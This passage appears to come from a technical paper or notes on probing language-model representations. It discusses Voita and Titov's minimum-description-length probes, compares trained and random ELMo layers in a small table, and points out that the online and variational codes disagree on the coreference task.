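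Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits $t_1$ labels without a probe, fits a probe to them, uses its probabilities to encode the next block of labels, refits it on everything sent so far, and continues. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ stages, the total is

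$$t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_i\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples. A layer gets a short code if the probe predicts well early on. Their variational code instead adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels.

This method addresses the probe's capacity, but it can also compare trained and random networks. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings, replaced the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, and fitted small nonlinear probes. The table gives trained and random values in pairs, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

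| Task and layer | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, layer 1 | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 | 209 / 273 |
| Phrase types, layer 1 | 86.4% / 77.6% | 570 / 1,081 | 603 / 877 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2% / 90.4% | 55 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 |

They argue that accuracy hides the difference between trained and random layers, and the codes do make it easier to see. For parts of speech, though, the difference is hidden partly by how the results are presented. The two accuracies look close, but the random layers make almost twice as many errors, and with more than 200,000 test words, noise in the test set can't account for the gap.

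The online and variational codes disagree on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, although the paper reports that the codes agree. The online code favours ELMo's trained second layer, while the variational code slightly favours the random one. A researcher who used only one code could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about what training did.

For a linear probe, we can get much of the benefit of the online code without changing the measure. Fitting the probe to the trained network and to its null at several values of $P$ shows how quickly it learns from each. The kernel's learning curve predicts how the gap between the two should change with $P$ if the null behaves as the theory says.
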